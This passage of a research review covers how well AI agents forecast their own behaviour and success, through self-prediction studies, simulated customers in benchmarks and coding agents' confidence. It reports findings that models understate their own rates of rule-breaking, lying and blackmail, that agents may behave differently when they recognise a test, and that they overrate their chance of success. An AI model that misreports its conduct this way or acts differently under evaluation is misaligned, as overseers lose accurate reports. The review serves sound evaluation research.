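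The Diplomacy results suggest that access to information matters even more. With the same training and rules, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 24.4% when the other players' orders were missing. A competition program and its input normally determine the output completely, and the model is given both. It can also write down each intermediate value instead of guessing the result in one step. The household game's rules are just as fixed, but the text doesn't reveal what is in a closed drawer.

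The advantage would probably shrink for a program that depends on a live website or another person's reply, because its text alone doesn't determine its output. Maimon and colleagues tested only competition programs that fit in a single file. They also found that complex calculations, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms, were hard to simulate. A computer does these almost instantly, so an agent that can safely run its program should run it instead of simulating it. Simulation would be more useful for programs that take hours to run, such as some machine-learning experiments, but Maimon and colleagues didn't test any.

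## How well language models predict their own behaviour

An agent that imagines a task can be wrong about its own actions as well as their results. Suppose a shopping agent imagines that it will compare prices before it orders, but in 30% of real attempts it orders the first item it finds. This self-model error makes its forecast wrong even if it perfectly predicts how the shop will respond to each action.

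### The basic test

Researchers ask a model how it would answer a question, then ask it the question in a separate conversation and compare the prediction with the answer. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict a property of the answer, such as its second character, because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the question. The models also had to reply immediately, so they couldn't write out the answer first.

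A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. Almost any model can predict that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 will be 6. Language models learn from much the same text and resemble one another, so a model can often predict itself by knowing how models in general behave. A test of self-knowledge must therefore check whether the model predicts itself better than another model predicts it, an advantage researchers call privileged access.

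If models have no privileged access to their own behaviour, an operator who mainly wants an accurate forecast could get an equally good one by asking a different model, or a better one by measuring similar agents.

### The dispute over privileged access

Before fine-tuning, the models that Binder and colleagues tested predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of questions they had left out of the training. They also trained other models on the same examples, so that they could compare each model with another that had the same information about its behaviour.

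| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the rival's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

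Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself internally. Asked for the second letter of how it would continue an unfinished sentence about a mountain, it might work out that it would write "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Two further results fit this idea. Llama became better at predicting how often it would give less likely answers, although its training examples contained only its most likely ones. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers. Without any training in predicting its new behaviour, GPT-4o did so with 35.4% accuracy, compared with 21.7% for its old behaviour.

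The ability was limited to short answers. When models predicted the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Forecasting a task with fifty actions requires predicting far more. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

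*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objected that the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o might predict Llama badly just because it is a different kind of model, so a fairer comparison would use a model nearly identical to Llama.

One study tested 21 openly available models, including copies of one model trained from different random starts. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to each sentence in pairs that were nearly identical, one grammatical and one not, and then asked the model which sentence was better English. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a closely related model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

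This does not refute the earlier finding, because the task was different and the models had not been trained to predict their own behaviour. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might give a positive result, and *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that their conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect.

I also think their test is a poor way to rule out self-simulation. If a model answered by simulating itself perfectly, its replies would match its own probabilities exactly, and another model's probabilities as closely as the two models resemble each other. Similarity would then explain every match, so an analysis that controls for it would find no extra advantage when a model is compared with itself. The low correlations are stronger evidence against self-simulation. Perfect self-simulation would give a correlation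 of 1 between a model's replies and its own probabilities, but in the grammar experiment no correlation exceeded 0.25.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) again compared how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well other models predict it, without fine-tuning or written reasoning. In two of the four tasks, a model had to predict a particular word of its own reply, or the choice it would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. In the other two, it had to identify which wording of a question had produced one of its replies, or write clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did. If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

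The study didn't control for how similar the models were, so the objection from Song and colleagues still applies. The dilemmas instead compare a model with itself. GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would choose after reasoning were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, though this result covers only choices between two actions.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether models can notice their current internal states, which is a different ability from predicting what they will do over a whole task. Lindsey inserted the internal activity pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

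### Predicting how often something will happen

Most of these tests concern one reply to one prompt, but operators usually want to know a rate, such as how often an agent will break a rule across many situations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict such rates for their own behaviour.

The study's nine evaluations measured demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to a user's pressure, choosing wrong answers for extra points, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. It tested twelve model entries from six labs. Six were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

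Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of whether models give in to pressure, each condition is a subject such as chemistry, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. The model predicts a rate for every condition, and the researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. If the model predicts the same rate for every condition, they count the correlation as zero. The table gives the averages over all models and evaluations with usable data.

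| Information | Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
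| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. The models' predictions from the exact items also matched other models' behaviour (a correlation of 0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27).

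Similar behaviour among the models could explain this on the knowledge test, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. But on the airline's rules about 97% was specific to one model, and the models still predicted themselves poorly, with a correlation of 0.11 when predicting from the exact items. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models saw only the opening of each conversation and had to guess the rest.

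The knowledge test is the closest to a success forecast. The correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.06 when the model was given a description of each subject, and 0.43 when it was given the questions. Other models' measured accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, because the models tended to score low on the same subjects.

A model can also score low because it won't admit to a behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pressure 0% of the time in every subject. To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a survey technique in which the model says only how many behaviours on a list it would show, without saying which ones. In a trial with six models and four evaluations, the average correlation was still zero. Asking the model which of two situations made the behaviour more likely worked better, with a correlation of 0.22 from descriptions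 alone.

The study found no clear evidence that larger models describe themselves better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for frontier models' self-reports was 0.02 higher than for smaller models'. The 95% interval, −0.12 to +0.17, doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

### The flattering bias

Asking models about "you" shifted the rates they predicted but didn't make the predictions more accurate. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher accuracy for themselves, by 7 points with only a description and 2 points with the exact items.

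When asked what a typical assistant would do, a model seems to estimate a frequency, but when asked what it would do itself, it tends to state a policy ("I would not") and answer 0%. In a check of the wording, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about agents in general.

If success includes following the rules, an agent that overrates its skill and underrates its chance of breaking a rule makes two errors that both raise its forecast of success.

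Asking models about agents in general, rather than about themselves, reduces the average bias but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. Across all the evaluations, the rates models predicted for themselves from descriptions alone were 19 points too low on average, while the rates they predicted for agents in general were 7 points too low. The typical size of the error was 25 points for the question about themselves and 27 for the general question. On the test of choosing wrong answers for extra points, models' flattering predictions about themselves were closer, at 2 points too low, while the general question gave rates 31 points too high.

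### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models had to predict how much more readily they would affirm something when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". All four improved on kinds of question they had not trained on. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the correlation between its predictions and its actual behaviour rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

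But the training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. The difference between the two affirmation rates moved by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 points in Gemma-4-31B.

Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 30% of attempts. Its developers train it to state that rate, and the training happens to lower the real rate to 20%. The agent now states 30%, which was its rate before the training. The developers can measure the behaviour again and retrain, but the next round may change the rate again. The stated rate gets closer to the real one only if each round changes the behaviour less than the last.

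The improvement was also narrow, and learning to state rates didn't help the models predict their behaviour from exact test items. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because no single computation contains a rate across hundreds of situations, so training can only teach the model to recall the number. By contrast, when a model predicts the second character of a reply, the computation that would produce the reply is available inside it, and training can connect the prediction to that computation.

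Leaving the original model unchanged is one way to avoid altering the behaviour it is meant to predict. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a frozen model describe behaviours it acquired in fine-tuning. The add-on revealed all seven of the hidden behaviours they tested, such as switching to French after a trigger word, but it doesn't forecast how often a behaviour will occur.

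### The real model in stand-in scenarios

A developer can avoid the problem of self-description by running the model. Blandfort and Pawar also did this, in their study's most direct test of self-simulation. GPT-5.5 read an abstract description of each condition and wrote 25 scenarios to stand in for the real test. The model under test acted in each scenario twice, and another language model judged whether it had shown the behaviour. The forecast was the share of runs that showed the behaviour.

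This is the same procedure as the delivery robot's 1,000 simulated trips. The policy was exact because it was the model itself, but the forecasts had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the model's measured behaviour.

The scenarios provoked the behaviour less strongly than the real tests did, so the forecasts were 11 points too low on average. On the knowledge test the correlation was 0.01, perhaps because the generated chemistry questions were easier than the ones in the test. The judge may also have introduced errors.

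The average behaviour of other models in the real test conditions had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's actual behaviour. It was a much better predictor than the model's own behaviour in situations that differed from the test.

Rates in the stand-in scenarios were somewhat closer to the actual rates than the models' own estimates from a description were, with an average error of 20 points compared with 25. However, the scenarios were a poor guide to which conditions were riskier.

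The simulations also worked well on the evaluation of blackmail and other harmful acts, with a correlation of 0.56, when the generator reduced each scenario to the decision that mattered. When the generator could see the exact test prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. It copied the look of an email inbox but usually left out the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of one lethal scenario, although their rates of harmful behaviour in the original were as high as 85%. A simulation that looks realistic can therefore give a worse forecast than a crude one that includes the right pressure.

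### Imagining oneself and calling a copy

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could work out what it would have decided without knowing a person's race and gender. They gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 520 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each description included the person's race and gender. They compared each model's imagined answer with its true one, which they could get by removing those details and running the model again.

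The table shows the average distance between each model's answer and its truly blinded answer. Distances are in logits, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no".

| Instruction | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only a version without them, shown in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

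Telling the models to imagine they didn't know something made their answers worse than giving them no instruction. When the models were asked to simulate themselves, their answers moved away from what they would really have said. A distance of 1.34 logits changes the odds by a factor of about 4, and 5.46 logits by a factor of about 235. Even a correctly edited description didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

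The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves, which couldn't see the conversation. When the copy had received a properly edited description and the model could read its answer, the model's own answers came closer to the blinded ones than under any other instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any race or gender.

A model that calls a copy of itself avoids the self-model error, because the copy's reply is a real sample of the model's behaviour rather than the model's description of itself. This method also works for long tasks, where internal self-simulation fails. Christian and Mazor argue that the advantage may last as models improve, because a more capable model also has more complicated behaviour to predict. To forecast its success at a task, an agent could start 100 copies on the task in a software sandbox and count how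 many finish it.

But the copy's output depends on the prompt it receives. When the models were told to ignore race and gender and wrote their own calls to the copy, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the calls and Qwen in 78%. Some calls omitted the question. Even an exact copy can't correct these errors, because they are in the simulated situation, like those in the stand-in scenarios.

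An agent may also overrule the copy. In a second experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and another person, after a copy that didn't know which side was the user's had given its verdict. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Its final decisions were therefore still biased towards the user, though less than before. A forecast based on the copy alone would leave out this bias, because an agent that reads the copy's verdict before deciding has a different policy from the copy.

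### Expecting a weaker self

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes an error that, unlike the flattering bias, makes agents look worse than they are. It can occur even when a model predicts its training data perfectly.

A developer can train a network to predict recorded games, then use it as a player by specifying that the game ended in a win and having it choose the moves that would then be likely. The network rates each opening by how the recorded players went on to play, although it may play much better itself. It therefore plans as if a less competent agent will choose its later moves, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

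In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond won, because the rest chose a heart later. Winners were therefore twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond, and a new agent that imitates them starts with a heart two thirds of the time.

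If the agent starts with a diamond, it always chooses two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same. Its real chance of winning after a diamond is therefore 100%, while the forecast from the recorded games is 25%.

Douglas and colleagues prove that the agent approaches the best strategy if developers repeatedly retrain the network on the agent's own games and every move had some chance of being chosen at the start. The table shows this calculation for the card game. Each forecast is the success rate in the games the network trained on.

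| Agent | Starts with a diamond | Forecast | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 38% | 67% |
| Second | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Third | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| Fourth | 80% | 83% | 90% |

The forecast is always based on the agent's previous version, as it was for the models trained on their own records. This agent keeps improving, so its forecast stays too low.

The researchers also tested retraining on noughts and crosses, with a small network playing against random moves. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the network's average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but in theory it is guaranteed to fall only in the long run. Developers of current assistants already train them on their own output, which should reduce the error, but these experiments don't show how much of it remains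 in a large language model.

The same paper describes a related error that makes forecasts too high. Suppose a network learns from traders who have private information and always make a profit. Both buying and selling lead to profit in its training data, so the network treats its own guess about which to do as evidence that it has the information, and predicts a profit from any trade it makes. Without the information, that prediction is right only half the time.

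Douglas and colleagues reproduced this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The recorded players knew the code, but the network could learn only part of it. Before retraining, it wrongly expected its guesses to open the lock. Retraining on its own attempts cut the measured error in this expectation from 1.39 to 0.18, while its accuracy in finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

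## Testing agents against simulated people

A developer can forecast how often a customer-service agent will succeed by running the agent itself and simulating only the customers. The agent uses its real instructions and tools, while a second language model plays the customer. The agent's success rate in these conversations is the forecast for its success rate with human customers. The forecast uses the agent's actual policy, but it can still be wrong because the simulated customers are part of the world model and may not behave like human customers.

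A widely used benchmark of this kind, τ-bench, covers an airline and an online shop. Each task has three steps:

1. The language model playing the customer receives a description of what the customer wants and knows. For example, the customer may want to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches.
2. The simulated customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent can look up and change records, but it has to follow the company's rules.
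3. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct final state.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested these forecasts by recruiting 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three human conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

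### How simulated customers behave

The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to volunteer more information. In one task, where a customer had to return an air purifier, the human participant first gave only a name and postcode, revealed further details only when the agent asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, explained in full sentences what it knew and what it had forgotten, and finished in three turns.

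The simulators erred in different directions when something was unclear. GPT-4o expressed doubt even when its instructions were unambiguous, while UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, sounded certain in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

People pushed back more bluntly than GPT-4o when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. These are selected examples. The researchers counted expressions across all messages, so the counts show how customers tended to talk, but not how they responded to a particular mistake.

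### The effect on success rates

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as high as 77.8%. Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier, because it rarely has to extract missing details or recover from a misunderstanding.

The four models trained to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes earlier work in which more realistic simulated users lowered assistants' apparent performance. But a lower success rate isn't evidence of realism by itself, since a simulated customer who forgets what to ask for also lowers it.

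The simulator that most resembled people overall did not come closest to their success rates. The researchers sorted tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across the levels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average gap of 8.1 points, the same as the gap between separate groups of people, but it scored only 60.3 out of 100 on an overall index of similarity to people, which combines behaviour, ratings and success rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 76.0, but an average gap of 11.9 points.

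The human rate is also an imperfect standard. The participants were playing a role, and someone who really needs a refund might be more persistent or less patient. The researchers also kept only conversations that GPT-5 rated as good role-playing, which may have removed some failures caused by careless participants.

### Ratings by simulated customers

A simulated customer can also judge an agent's success by filling in a survey. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings with the participants' ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 levels higher than the participants did on a three-level scale. Its overall score was also higher, by 18% of the scale, although it rated task completion slightly lower.

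The results of the database check also differed from people's judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Either can be wrong, because the benchmark has known faults in its tasks and scoring, and a satisfied customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record.

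### Changing only the simulating model

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent's apparent success rate moved by almost nine points although the agent hadn't changed. Some of that is chance, since the rates for Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 each had a standard deviation of more than three points over three runs. Other benchmarks may be less sensitive. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across the models that simulated the user, though its agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 in that role and 44.5 with GPT-5.

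### A calibration error of 15.1 points

The researchers then compared simulated customers with people on 18 of the tasks. They first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, so each task had a simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They chose three tasks at each level and had participants attempt them with the same agent. Their measure is:

ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

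Here sᵢ is the simulated success rate at level i, hᵢ is the success rate with people, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human attempts. The formula is the standard expected calibration error, with the simulated rate as the forecast. The error was 15.1 percentage points for participants in the United States.

The forecasts were too low for some tasks and too high for others. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation did so only 39.0% of the time with people. These errors partly cancelled out, so across all 18 tasks the simulated average of 50% was less than five points above the human average of 45.2%.

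Part of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers chose them. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, so any error at that level must be an underestimate. A task with a true simulated success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time and then count as impossible. This is a selection bias, because choosing the tasks with the worst results also picks out some that failed by chance. More simulated runs of the chosen tasks would show how much of the 30.8-point gap remains.

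The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and the customer alone for 40.0%. In the conversations with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's execution and overlook its handling of confused or incomplete requests.

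### Different errors for different groups

The same simulated forecast applied to every group of participants, but the agent served some groups better than others. The researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and also recruited people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Participants | Success rate | Simulated average (50%) minus success rate | ECE |
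|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | −0.6 points | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | +10.6 points | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | +3.8 points | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | +6.5 points | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | +6.3 points | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the average forecast was almost exactly right, but the forecasts for individual levels were not. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the average forecast was more than 10 points too high. The difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. The differences between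 countries were not significant.

The recruitment method makes it impossible to separate dialect from other differences between the two American groups. Whatever the cause, a company that checked its simulator only against the first group would conclude that the average forecast was accurate and then overestimate how well the agent serves the second group.

### The vocabulary of robotics

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose describing such errors in the terms that roboticists use. They define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as:

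G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

ψₛ is the policy's score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in reality. For the most lenient simulator in the study by Zhou and colleagues, G is 77.8 − 63.6, or 14.2 points.

The proposal then divides the causes among the four parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. The last column of the table shows the scheme applied to simulated customers.

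| Part | Meaning | Example from the proposal | Example with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent sees | Typing errors or another language | Real messages are short and incomplete |
| Action | What the agent can do | Several tools that look alike | The live system has tools the test lacks |
| Transition | What happens next | A tool times out | A customer gets annoyed after a mistake |
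| Reward | What counts as success | The test ignores cost and delay | The database is correct but the customer is dissatisfied |

For example, GPT-5's error rate in calling tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English. Models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language when the software expected English. A test with only English-speaking simulated customers would miss these errors.

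Liu and colleagues treat users' messages as observations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the user as the transition function, because each message depends on what the assistant has just said. This seems to describe a long conversation better. If a simulated customer forgives an early mistake that a real customer would not, every later message starts from a friendlier situation, so the simulator's error can accumulate as errors do in a robot's world model.

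The shared vocabulary helps developers find causes, but it doesn't measure them. G is a single average, so the effects of a customer who is too cooperative and a judge who is too strict can cancel out. To measure one cause, a developer has to change one part at a time, as Seshadri and colleagues did with the simulating model. The definition also assumes that π is the same in simulation and in use, but an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

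### Whether randomising the customers would help

Liu and colleagues recommend domain randomisation, which means training agents in varied simulators, as roboticists already do. According to *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the purpose is to make real conditions less likely to fall outside the training conditions. For customer service, this could mean simulating impatient, vague or suspicious people as well as cooperative ones.

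Simulating more varied customers could make the agent better, but it corrects the forecast only if the proportions of each type are about right. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of patient customers and 40% of impatient ones, and a fifth of real customers are impatient. Its real success rate is 72%. A simulator with only patient customers forecasts 80%, which is 8 points too high. A simulator that picks the two types equally often forecasts 60%, which is 12 points too low.

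The evidence on training is mixed. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes PPol, a program that writes varied personas (instructions for how a simulated customer should behave). An automated search repeatedly revised the program so that the customers behaved more like the people in recorded conversations and covered more of the range of human behaviour. Agents trained with these customers had 23% higher task success with live people than the default baselines. Because the personas were fitted to human data, the result supports training with realistic variety but doesn't show that arbitrary randomness would help.

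Suh and colleagues compared several simulators for training a writing and chat assistant. Training with a simple role-playing model raised the assistant's score with that model from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but in a study with 283 people, participants preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. This looks much like model exploitation. Training with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised that share to 58%. On a benchmark of real requests, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 55% of the time after training with the simple role-playing model, 61% with randomly chosen personas, and 68% with the fine-tuned simulator.

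Training with a cruder kind of randomness didn't help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly removed sentences from simulated customers' replies before the agent saw them. In one set of shop tasks, an agent trained on complete replies succeeded 53.9% of the time when it received complete replies, but 41.2% when about 40% of the sentences were missing. An agent trained with that many sentences missing did no better on the incomplete replies, succeeding 39.2% of the time. Telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask about five times as often after a gap, but had almost no effect on success. A different training method, in which the agent wrote down what it still needed to know, improved results on a second benchmark.

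*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on forecasting. It compares several ways of writing personas, using 483 human conversations in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each simulated success rate was from that figure, for three models playing the customer. RealUserSim bases its personas on real conversations. CUE, the paper's own method, trains a network to turn a recorded conversation into instructions for the simulator.

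| Personas | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

PPol, which had improved agents in training, made the forecast worse with all three models. It scored higher than RealUserSim and CUE on a measure of human-like behaviour, but its developers had optimised it for the features that measure uses. CUE clearly improved the forecast with only one model. CUE's developers ran all the comparisons and had to adapt the rival methods to their own test. Even their results don't show that adding personas reliably makes a forecast more accurate.

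Prompting for variety may also fail to produce it. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The share expressing emotion fell from 1.3%, the same as the human share, to 0.7%. The average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 percentage points to 29.

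Randomising the customers is therefore reasonable for training and for finding weaknesses, and the spread of results shows how much the forecast depends on the type of customer. To combine those results into one success rate, a developer needs to know how common each type is among the agent's real customers. An error that all the simulated customers share will still remain, and only trials with people can reveal it. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the developer chooses that set at random within each level of difficulty, the paired simulated and human results can also correct the forecast, as they do for robots.

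## What happens when language-model agents are asked for their chance of success

The quickest way to get a success forecast from a language-model agent is to ask it for a percentage, which requires no rollouts. Simulating the task takes much more time and computing, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting forecast is more accurate. On hard coding tasks, stated forecasts are easy to improve on because they are far too high and barely differ between the tasks agents complete and the tasks they fail.

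### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Three models attempted every task. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success before the work and again afterwards, when it could also read the finished patch (the proposed code change). In another version, they instructed this agent to look for bugs in the patch before giving a number.

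| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

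Gemini forecast a 77% chance of success for its finished patches, but only 22% of them worked. Always forecasting each model's true success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The agents' own forecasts were worse, with best scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

Reading the patch didn't appear to help the agents tell good patches from bad ones. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, so the study doesn't establish that reading the patch made them worse at this. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

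A plausible patch may reassure a forecasting agent even when the patch is wrong. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecast chance of success was 45%, with a warning that the agent might not know the exact name of the underlying setting. After reading the patch, the forecasting agent found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

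The researchers also asked for forecasts when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its true success rate. But the forecasts fell by about the same amount whether the attempt went on to succeed or fail, so the drop was little help in deciding which attempts to stop.

Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts by 12 to 15 percentage points. For Gemini and Claude, the forecasts fell further on failed patches than on successful ones, although the difference could be due to chance. In a task from a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output.

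For GPT-5.2-Codex, the forecasts fell by 11 points on one group and 12 on the other, much like subtracting a constant. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, cut the calibration error of the ordinary forecasts from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs left an error of 0.30. But forecasting 35% every time would also bring the error close to zero, and rescaling did not make the forecasts any more useful for distinguishing good patches from bad ones.

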